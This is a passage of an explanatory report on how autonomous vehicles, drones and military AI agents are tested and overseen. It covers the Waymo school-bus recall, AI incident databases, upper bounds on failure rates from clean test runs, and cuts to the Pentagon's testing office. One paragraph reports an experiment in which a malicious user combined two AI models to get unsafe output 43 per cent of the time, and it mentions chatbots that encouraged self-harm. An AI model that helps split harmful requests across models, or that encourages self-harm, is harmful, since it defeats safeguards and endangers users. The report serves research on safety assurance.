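Koopman also writes that Waymo seems to have had two failed fixes. The school district likewise treats the November update and the December recall as separate attempts, but according to Waymo's recall report they were the same software, so it may be fairer to count one. His broader criticism applies either way. He asks how anyone can trust a company that says it has fixed a problem after it has already been wrong about that, and who besides the company should help decide whether to keep operating. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. A person who passed school buses dozens of times would probably have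 lost their licence, and he suggests something like a points system for automated drivers.

A supporter of Waymo could reasonably object that shutting down the whole fleet over a rare fault would lead to more injuries overall, because Waymo is a safer driver than the people who would replace it. This objection is weaker against the school district's request, which covered one city and certain hours. Children getting on or off a bus also face most of the danger from this fault, while most of the safety gains go to other road users.

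### An investigator without regulatory power

The NTSB opened its school-bus investigation in January 2026, although nobody had been injured. The NTSB is independent of both Waymo and NHTSA, whereas the military services investigated themselves. Waymo and the school district are parties to the investigation, but the NTSB determines the probable cause.

The NTSB publishes the probable cause and a file of evidence when it finishes a case. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page includes the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The board blamed the driver, who had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's oversight of testing. A recall report, which covers one manufacturer's defect and its remedy, would not normally examine a state's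 oversight.

The NTSB has since added the 25 March violation to the school-bus case. In early December 2026 it had not yet published a probable cause, and NHTSA's recall query was also open. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. By then Waymo will probably have replaced the software involved many times. The report's recommendations could still help other robotaxi companies, which otherwise learn little about how a competitor's fix failed.

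The NTSB issues recommendations to companies, regulators and local authorities and tracks their replies, but nobody has to follow the recommendations. According to Koopman, it has rated several responses from NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to its recommendations on automated vehicles as unacceptable. Some of those recommendations date back to 2015.

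## Incident databases and what they can count

The NTSB and NHTSA look at American roads, while incident databases include published accounts from any country and industry. The databases' totals depend partly on who reports a failure and how somebody labels it, so they don't directly measure how often AI fails.

### How three collections gather cases

The compilers of the AI Incident Database found its first records by searching Google for keywords and reading promising links from the first three pages of results. Members of the public now submit most of the material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

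Human editors then decide what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors can include an event if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system, even if the system was neither defective nor the main cause. They normally count ten articles about one crash as one incident, and they record what the articles allege without ruling on whether it is true.

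Atherton and McGregor define near harm strictly. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. This rule excludes cases where a safeguard worked, but it also discards information an engineer would want, since a machine whose emergency stop trips every day is probably closer to an accident than one whose stop never trips.

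The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and far more automated collection. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events.
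3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software compares the new summary with existing ones, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD's monitor includes no human check of individual entries, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the news reports. The monitor is likely to count articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor in 2026, the database had 1,460 incidents, and the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

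The Machine Record is a register of incidents involving commercial physical robots. A case based on news needs sources from two independent web domains, but a single document from a regulator or court is enough. For example, the entry for a 2018 death in an American robot cell relies on one OSHA record and lists the location as "not established". Any company named in a case can publish an unedited reply.

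None of the three collections fits edge deployments well. Editors of an AI database have to decide whether a mine truck that follows a programmed route counts as AI. That question doesn't arise for the Machine Record, which covers robots in general but leaves out military drones.

Official records have a similar problem with definitions. Layne thought his keyword search for American robot deaths had probably missed some, and suggested that searching for "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more. Keyword searches can also return too much, as in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot", which include a case titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

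### Entries that mislead

According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks*, an "AI-enabled target recognition error" reportedly led to more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran. This apparently refers to the Minab school strike, which officials have blamed mainly on an outdated database entry. An AI model also labelled the event a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had reported harm from software for detecting naval mines in the Strait of Hormuz, a separate matter from the strike. The entry still lists "death" as a type of harm.

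A researcher who counts only incidents would therefore leave this entry out, while one who adds up deaths across the whole monitor would include more than 160 that nobody has traced to a recognition error. The models may have based the summary and the label on different articles. A human editor who read the whole entry would probably have noticed the mismatch.

Incident databases can also record successes as incidents. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* concerns the firing in which Taiwan's drones hit all their targets. The model labelled this an incident on the grounds that using the drones "directly leads to harm (military strikes)", although the strikes were on practice targets at sea. By that reasoning, every successful use of an AI weapon would be an incident. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier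 Robots in Ukraine* (2026) records only the delivery of two robots for testing. Neither entry belongs in a count of failures, though someone tracking the spread of autonomous weapons might want both.

Merging incidents can distort both their count and their recorded cause. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* combines the capsized towboat of June 2025 and the collision in July into one record, and attributes both to AI malfunctions. The evidence doesn't establish that cause for either accident. The June accident began with an operator's mistaken message, and nobody has published whether software or a person was steering in July.

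The OECD database seems to have recorded one event twice, after a humanoid robot thrashed about in China. In OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), the robot knocks over its controlling computer during a test, and people regain control only by cutting the power. In OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), dated three days later, a robot attached to a crane flails its arms and damages property. The two summaries describe the setting differently, which may be why the software did not merge them.

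Mengesha and colleagues measured how much such problems can inflate a total. They searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year, six of them individual cases, so human editing seems to help a good deal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, therefore describes its totals as counts of reported incidents rather than distinct failures.

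Human raters can disagree even on seemingly simple labels. When three raters judged whether database entries described an injury or property damage involving an autonomous vehicle, their average agreement was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What 480 incidents show about monitoring

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study whether organisations keep checking their AI systems after release. They screened 1,365 records with text-matching software and then by hand, keeping 1,123 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then removed about half by excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation. Two more rounds of manual review removed scams, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, leaving 480 incidents as the basis for all their findings.

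They compared these incidents with the EU's AI Act and data-protection law (GDPR), and with a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. Software searched the incident reports for keywords and combined the results with database fields such as severity. Words like "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. They rated each incident against each rule that applied as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

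In 77.1 per cent of 480 incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Organisations had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 per cent of cases, but usually only after harm and under outside pressure. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders detected 456 of the incidents (95 per cent). Organisations complied at least partly with the monitoring rule in 87.5 per cent of the 24 incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders detected.

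The 77.1 per cent is a weak measure of how many organisations failed to monitor. A news story about a crash may not mention monitoring, and a keyword search can't show whether the company did none or the story left it out. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so the earlier incidents could not have breached it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing public documentation may reflect a limit of reporting. They say their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment and recommend checking it against expert judgment.

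The large gap between incidents that insiders detected and those that outsiders detected comes partly from the method. The indicator for compliance with the monitoring rule combined monitoring keywords with how the incident came to light, so an incident that a company found through its own monitoring was likely to score well on monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues also caution that 24 cases is a small group and that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

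They also warn that the database probably misses problems that organisations find and fix before anyone outside hears of them. This could greatly distort its figures on who detects failures. For example, companies might catch 9,000 of 10,000 failures and outsiders the other 1,000. If 24 of the failures caught by companies and 456 of those found by outsiders reached the database, it would show that outsiders detected 95 per cent of failures, when companies had in fact caught 90 per cent.

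The best-supported finding is that outsiders can seldom check from published accounts of an AI failure whether anyone was monitoring the system. The incidents involve AI of every kind, including hiring and health care software, so the percentages may not apply to drones or mine trucks.

### Hours of use, unreported failures and classified failures

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, such as hours of use or miles driven. Calculating a failure rate from public reports would also require knowing how many failures went unreported and how many are classified.

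Here is an invented fleet of military drone boats over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| All failures | 20 | 40 |
| Classified failures | 10 | 10 |
| Unclassified failures that nobody reported publicly | 6 | 10 |
| Public reports | 4 | 20 |
| Public reports per 1,000 hours | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Failures per 1,000 hours | 2 | 1 |

Public reports rise fivefold from the first year to the second, while the failure rate halves. Adjusting for hours of use corrects only part of this discrepancy. Reports per 1,000 hours still rise by a quarter, because the public learns of only a fifth of the failures in the first year but half in the second.

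Driverless cars are a real case in which accounting for exposure changes the conclusion. In Mengesha and colleagues' analysis, the number of relevant crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven grew from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Reported crashes therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

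The mileage is the less reliable part of this calculation because it relies on an industry association's figures and milestones that Waymo announced. The regulator also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, which would lower the later rate even if the cars drove no better. But at the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports. To explain the whole improvement, the rule change would have to have eliminated about 740 of them, which seems unlikely because it covered only half the year.

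Unreported failures are harder to estimate. A failure appears in a database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved and records it, the record reaches someone who reports it, and the database picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel in which losses compound. If 80 per cent of failures survived each step, about 26 per cent would reach the database (0.8⁶). If half survived each step, fewer than 2 per cent would.

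The databases also miss some incidents more often than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which links 1,901 incidents to companies' financial filings, cautions that the databases rely on media coverage and so overrepresent large English-speaking companies. A Waymo car that hits a parked van in San Francisco is much more likely to be recorded than a driverless truck that does the same in a Chinese quarry. Reports also increase when the public becomes more interested in AI, but each incident may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

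Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between two lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, the second list contains 40 per cent of the first. If it contains the same share of all cases, there are about 200 in total (80 ÷ 0.4). This works only if the lists are independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on the news, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If the two lists in the example shared 60 cases instead of 40, the estimate would fall to about 133.

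Neither method helps much with estimating the number of classified failures. A funnel estimate requires a rough idea of what share of failures reaches the database, and a failure that an armed force keeps secret will normally be missing from both lists. Classified failures are probably not a random sample either, since armed forces have a strong reason to classify reports of weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. If a navy declassified ten years of test failures, the counts for those years could jump without any change in how reliable its boats had been.

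## How much testing it takes to find such failures

Counts of published incidents can't give a failure rate, but testers who record every run can calculate an upper limit on the rate, even if no run fails. That limit is often much higher than a clean record suggests.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails on each run with probability p, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest p they can't rule out solves this equation:

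(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

For 30 clean runs, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 10 per cent on the failure rate. The exact limit is 9.5 per cent, because the thirtieth root of 0.05 is 0.905. Showing that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995 clean runs. A machine with 30 clean runs may fail far less often than 9.5 per cent of the time, but 30 runs are too few to show it.

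Important software has had faults in this range. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini mention in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Thirty trial starts would have had a 64 per cent chance of missing that fault.

Showing that very rare failures are rare enough takes an impractical amount of testing. American drivers have slightly more than one fatality per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car does no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, according to a calculation that Bishop and colleagues cite. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was adding in 2025, this would take more than two and a half years, and the company would change the software many times during that period. In civil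 aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours without such a failure to show. For software, Western regulators check that the developers followed good practice instead of asking for such a demonstration.

### Checking a software fix

Suppose a drone boat stalls on average once in 200 runs. Engineers change the software and then run the boat 50 times without a stall. If the change did nothing, the boat would still have a 78 per cent chance of completing those 50 runs without stalling (0.995⁵⁰). Bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes 598 runs without a stall.

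Engineers need far fewer tests if they know what triggers the failure. If a certain malformed command stalls the old software half the time, five clean responses from the new software are enough, because an unfixed fault would produce five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But those five runs test only that trigger. Waymo's school-bus update likewise dealt with only one cause of illegal passing.

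When a system fails during an acceptance test and is repaired, testers can discard the earlier results and start counting again from zero, or they can keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain why the second approach is stricter. In one of their examples, a system must handle 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing, but the required total rises to 9,229 if it fails once. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it would need to handle 4,602 more demands without failing under the first approach and 8,229 under the second. The second approach requires this extra testing even when engineers fully understand the repair, but it protects a buyer who has only the maker's word that the repair worked.

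### Why real tests prove less

Boats that run the same software don't give independent results. If 100 boats run for 30 days without a failure, the 3,000 boat-days seem to put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But if the software has a flaw like the fog fault in the opening section, the test contains only 30 independent days of weather, and the whole fleet could still stop on up to 9.5 per cent of days.

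Researchers differ on how much the independence assumption matters. Bishop and colleagues consider it a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare, while Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. The approximation seems safer for a few trucks on separate routes than for a fleet that gets the same update on the same night. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a method assessors can use to check how much a claim depends on the assumption.

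The number of tests in each condition also matters. If only 30 of 3,000 clean runs took place on rainy nights, the failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore proposes a separate estimate for each kind of situation. Records also need to show the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by ignoring a real hazard. It shows that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that omit the type of failure, even when they try to use the logs cautiously.

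In war, the enemy chooses many of the conditions. A hundred flights without a failure against one type of jammer put an upper bound on the failure rate against that jammer. Once the enemy sees that the jammer doesn't work, it will try something else, and the earlier flights will be poor evidence of how the system will perform. Car makers can at least list the weather, road types and speeds their cars will meet, but Richard and colleagues point out that such a list is hard to make for a contested military setting.

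Updates also make earlier evidence count for less, as Koopman argued in Waymo's case. The calculations assume that neither the machine nor the way people use it changes. Bishop and colleagues note that an old record still counts if engineers can show convincingly that a change has not made the system less safe, a condition Waymo's August 2025 release would not have met.

### Causing the rare event

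Rare failures take many ordinary runs to find, so testers can often learn more by creating the circumstances that produce them. One way is fault injection, in which engineers cause a fault on purpose, for example by sending a wrong command or disconnecting a sensor.

Suppose a mine truck loses its wireless link in one run out of 1,000. Testers cut the link 30 times, and the truck behaves correctly each time. It could still mishandle up to 9.5 per cent of lost links, but because links drop so seldom, this would cause a failure in at most about one run in 10,500. Testers would need more than 31,000 clean runs of ordinary driving to show the same limit. Cutting the link deliberately reduces the testing needed only if testers know how often links drop, their artificial faults resemble the real ones, and someone has thought to test for that fault.

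Each simulated run costs little. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), Army testers can run far more trials on a digital model of a vehicle range than on the range itself, and can include weather that doesn't occur on the test day. But 3,000 simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator. If its designers left out fog, the runs don't test how the boats perform in it. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for proving their absence. Outdoor trials with links cut or jammed cover fewer cases but include real terrain, real antennas and operators who may react badly.

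Staged release limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes how operators starting up the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, can first restrict it to conditions in which a fault would do less harm, then widen the limits as measurements confirm that the protection works. In the drone-boat tow of June 2025, by contrast, a man was within a rope's length of a machine that was still in testing. However, a small first release takes longer to reveal a rare fault.

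Monitoring a system in use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, though by then someone may already have been in danger. It can also reveal disagreements about what counts as success. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that in many apparent failures, the system works properly but follows different values from those its users expect. But if operators relax safeguards to improve performance and nothing bad happens, the clean record may hide a growing risk, as *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) explains. Monitors should therefore count near misses and overridden safeguards as well as accidents.

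### Matching the test to the failure

Four of the failures in earlier sections would probably have needed different tests:

| Failure | Tests that would probably have exposed it | Tests that would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken command switches on a drone boat's autonomy during a tow | Sending the wrong command to a boat on a trailer | Simulated voyages that start at sea in the correct mode |
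| Jamming cuts a drone's control link | Flights against jammers like the enemy's, or a small first batch at the front | Any number of flights with clear signals |
| A mine truck restarts after a loss of link | Cutting and restoring links across a group of vehicles, with a dummy beside a stopped truck | Millions of kilometres of ordinary driving |
| Stale data keeps a school on a target list | Planting outdated entries and following them to final approval | Comparing the software's answers with the same database |

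In the Western Australian boarding incident, the trucks had stopped because other vehicles lost their links, so a trial that cut only one truck's own link would have missed the problem. Staged release would probably not have helped with the stale data. If wrong entries are rare, a small first batch of targets will probably contain none, and people may not notice any that it does contain. Tracking how often commanders bypassed warnings about old data might have helped before the strike.

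The useful tests in the table are fairly inexpensive because each one creates the condition that triggers the failure instead of waiting for it to occur. The right test is much easier to identify after an accident. Testers cannot try every conceivable wrong command and broken link, so they have to choose, and a list of past failures is a good place to start.

### Test methods for AI agents in command

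The machines discussed so far stay roughly the same from one run to the next, but AI agents may change. An agent pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, chooses its own sources and tools, and may keep memories between sessions. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised to test them rigorously.

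In August, Richard and colleagues asked whether current methods could support such a promise. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, focusing on American, British and NATO practice, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions beneath the practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents devise new actions as they go |
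| Testers know what inputs the system will get | Agents choose which sources to query |
| The connected tools and systems stay fixed | New tools and agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations accumulate |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Memories change behaviour without a new software version |
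| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free-form messages that nobody specified |
| A human operator can supervise | Agents are hard to understand and leave less time to step in |

The 3/n calculation depends on the fourth and fifth assumptions. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that tracks ships for successive watch teams. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the next officer can't tell them apart. The stored inferences also influence what the agent does next, but since nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test.

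For the seventh assumption, they cite an experiment with two AI models that each complied with under 3 per cent of a malicious user's requests. By combining the two, the user got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but testing each model separately would clearly have been falsely reassuring.

The assumptions are weakened but not destroyed. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents and test methods work, without running trials, and they could read only public documents. They think testers may still be able to support narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature. Testers might show that an agent is suitable for one bounded role, that its intermediate steps are acceptable as well as its final answer, that software blocks certain actions before they take effect, or that results vary between runs only within a measured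 range. Richard and colleagues did not assess ways to restore human supervision, so they propose no repair for the eighth assumption.

They leave the remaining uncertainty to governance. Evidence should expire under defined conditions, and a named person or body should own the risk that testing can't remove. A marked change in behaviour, or a new agent joining the group, should reopen approval even if the software version is the same. Buyers should also avoid relying on one or two underlying models, which could fail together for the same reason. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet worked out how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new review. Naming an owner also does little good unless that owner can withdraw the system.

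### Earlier and repeated tests with users

GAO argues that the Pentagon should change how it tests weapons, mainly because testers often find problems after a design is finished, and sometimes after production has begun, when repairs are slow and expensive. GAO compared Pentagon policies with practices at leading companies, which involve testers in early planning, test repeatedly as the design changes, and keep asking users for feedback. These companies also use digital twins, which are virtual models of a particular product.

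The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but those for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes GAO looked at said they had not asked testers for input while planning how to acquire the weapon. Leaving testers out can cause delays. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations.

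Early trials with ordinary operators seem particularly likely to catch confusing controls. The GARC drone boats got prominent displays of their current mode only after the June accident, and a few afternoons of trials with dock crews might have shown the need for them. But each redesign makes earlier clean runs less relevant, so repeated testing finds faults well without building a long record for any one version. To do both, developers need to stop changing the software at some point and run a longer test.

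GAO's evidence concerns speed and usefulness more than safety. GAO did not measure whether these practices uncover more dangerous faults, nor did it provide the cost estimate the Pentagon had requested. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was that the Navy include in its test plans agreements for continuing user feedback. The Navy replied that its policy is already for programmes to work with fleet operators, but GAO did not consider this equivalent.

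The Defense Department had already decided to cut staff at DOT&E when, in November 2025, the defense secretary ordered faster fielding, a more adaptable approach to testing, and less oversight of testing. Programs can field systems faster and still test them earlier, but less oversight makes it easier to skip the early testing.

### Fielding early and learning in use

If no practical test can show that a system is safe enough, limited use may be the only way to get the evidence. Aviation offers a precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before approval but eventually fly hundreds of millions of times. At the start, regulators can be confident only about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. A clean record then supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

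Bishop and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. The calculation starts with an assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system has no dangerous design fault, and assumes the worst about everything else. If that initial confidence is 92 per cent, an accident-free period supports 95 per cent confidence that no accident will happen during five times as much future operation. After one accident-free year, a mine with a fixed fleet could have this confidence about the next five years. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, it would apply to only about the next year and a half, because more trucks accumulate operating time faster. If the initial confidence is only 50 per cent, an accident-free year with a fixed fleet supports 95 per cent confidence about only the next ten weeks or so.

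Most of the confidence therefore has to come from checks made before release. The method also requires that the machine and its use stay the same and that later operation resembles early operation. A single accident would eliminate that confidence. Bishop and colleagues regard heavy trucks in an open mine as a favourable case because their task is limited and their surroundings are controlled. Cars sold to the public are a much harder case because makers update them often and they drive almost everywhere.

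*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk on self-driving vehicles, argues that relying on early accident-free operation exposes road users to undue risk, as does releasing updates in phases. It proposes basing confidence on the safety case, the structured argument for why a system is safe, rather than on miles driven. The objection is serious where outsiders bear the risk. Even 95 per cent confidence leaves a 5 per cent chance of an accident, and pedestrians did not agree to take part. Makers also have an interest in the results, and *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) predicts that they will schedule tests in the way most likely to demonstrate safety.

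The argument for early fielding is stronger in war, because soldiers are in danger while they wait for a better weapon, and makers can fully learn what enemy jammers do only in combat. Anduril redesigned the Ghost after it had trouble in Ukraine. But past performance is a reliable statistical guide only if conditions stay the same, and the enemy keeps adapting. Use at the front can therefore teach a maker what to fix without providing much statistical confidence about how the weapon will perform the next month.

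Early fielding seems reasonable if only a few units are issued and users know what hasn't been tested and have a backup. The maker also needs a report on every attempt to use the system, including the successful ones. A small reconnaissance drone can meet these conditions, since losing one usually means losing money and some information. The first mistake by an air-defence battery near a busy flight path may kill a friendly aircrew, so such a battery can't meet the conditions.

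## Audits of weapons testing and AI oversight in the US military

People who want to buy a weapon should not be relied on alone to judge whether it is ready, even for limited use. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, in 1983. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) attributes the decision to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's failed tests. In 1986 Congress also put DOT&E in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or ship to see whether it protects its crew. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

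The armed services run most operational tests themselves. DOT&E keeps a list of programmes to oversee, approves their test plans, and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. Its action officers each follow several programmes. The office's influence comes mainly from documenting defects before others decide whether to buy or field a weapon.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The order also abolished all but one of the office's senior executive positions and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

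GAO published a review of the changes on 30 June 2026. From January to June, its auditors compared DOT&E's staffing records from before and after the order, and interviewed officials from DOT&E, the deputy secretary's office and the department's personnel service. They also read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Their evidence concerns DOT&E's capacity, and much of it comes from what the remaining staff told them. They did not re-examine any weapon's test results or search for defects that DOT&E had missed.

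GAO gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

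The first column adds up to 89 rather than 126. The other 37 posts probably belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One covered networked, space and missile defence systems. The other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which may well have included AI.

The 76 per cent cut from 126 posts to 30 overstates the number of people who left. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. By January 2026 the office had recovered from its low of 30 to 45 authorised posts, a little over a third of the original number. The cyber programme had regained nine of its ten posts, but the air, naval and land areas, which presumably cover most military drones and drone boats, had 19 of their original 48.

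The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing, merged or were cancelled. The removals that matter most are those of programmes DOT&E decided no longer needed oversight.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, uses a narrower count. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that the number of programmes whose operational testing DOT&E oversees fell from 251 to 152 on the day of the Senate confirmation hearing for the office's new director, Amy Henninger. The programmes removed included the Army's new infantry rifle. Ninety-nine programmes would not all finish testing on the same day, so the drop looks more like a decision to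 oversee less than like ordinary turnover, although the office may update its list in batches.

DOT&E lost a larger share of its authorised posts than of the programmes it oversees. The number of programmes per post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts (265 ÷ 126) to 5.8 at the low point (173 ÷ 30), then fell to 3.8 after the partial recovery (173 ÷ 45), still nearly twice the original figure. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers.

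### Fast-track programmes

DOT&E oversees few of the fastest-moving weapons programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" procedure lets the services prototype and field weapons without many of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using this procedure. The law that defines the office's duties doesn't name these programmes, so DOT&E can leave them out.

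That number alone does not show a decline. Coverage was evidently a concern before the cuts, because DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to expand it. Action officers told GAO they were worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A service that wants to avoid an outside opinion already has about 95 examples of going without one, but GAO did not report a case in which a service had used the fast track to avoid those tests.

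### What the staff told the auditors

Action officers said they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They identified electronic warfare as one of the gaps in their expertise. This gap is worrying because jamming led to the most serious complaints about the Altius and Ghost drones in Ukraine. An action officer who knows little about jammers can check that a test plan includes one, but might not notice that the jammer is much weaker than the enemy's.

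The order also stopped work on the Institute for Defense Analyses' contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes. Action officers without supervisory rank took over the roles of the office's deputy directors, who had been senior executives roughly equal in standing to a two-star general. The lower rank probably matters in a dispute with a general who wants his weapon approved. DOT&E's director told GAO that he was working to turn the deputies' jobs into senior supervisory posts, though at a lower grade than before.

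The staff believe all of this makes it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented problems. They have an interest in a larger office, so it is reasonable to give their view somewhat less weight. But they also know which test plans they no longer have time to read, and the staffing records support their account of the workload.

GAO made no formal recommendations. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of fast-track programmes, whether DOT&E's director has enough say over staffing, and whether the Pentagon should have its own store of test data.

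### The argument for speed

Hegseth justified the cuts mainly on grounds of efficiency. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made a broader argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Slow acquisition can add operational risk because soldiers waiting for a new weapon must fight with an older one.

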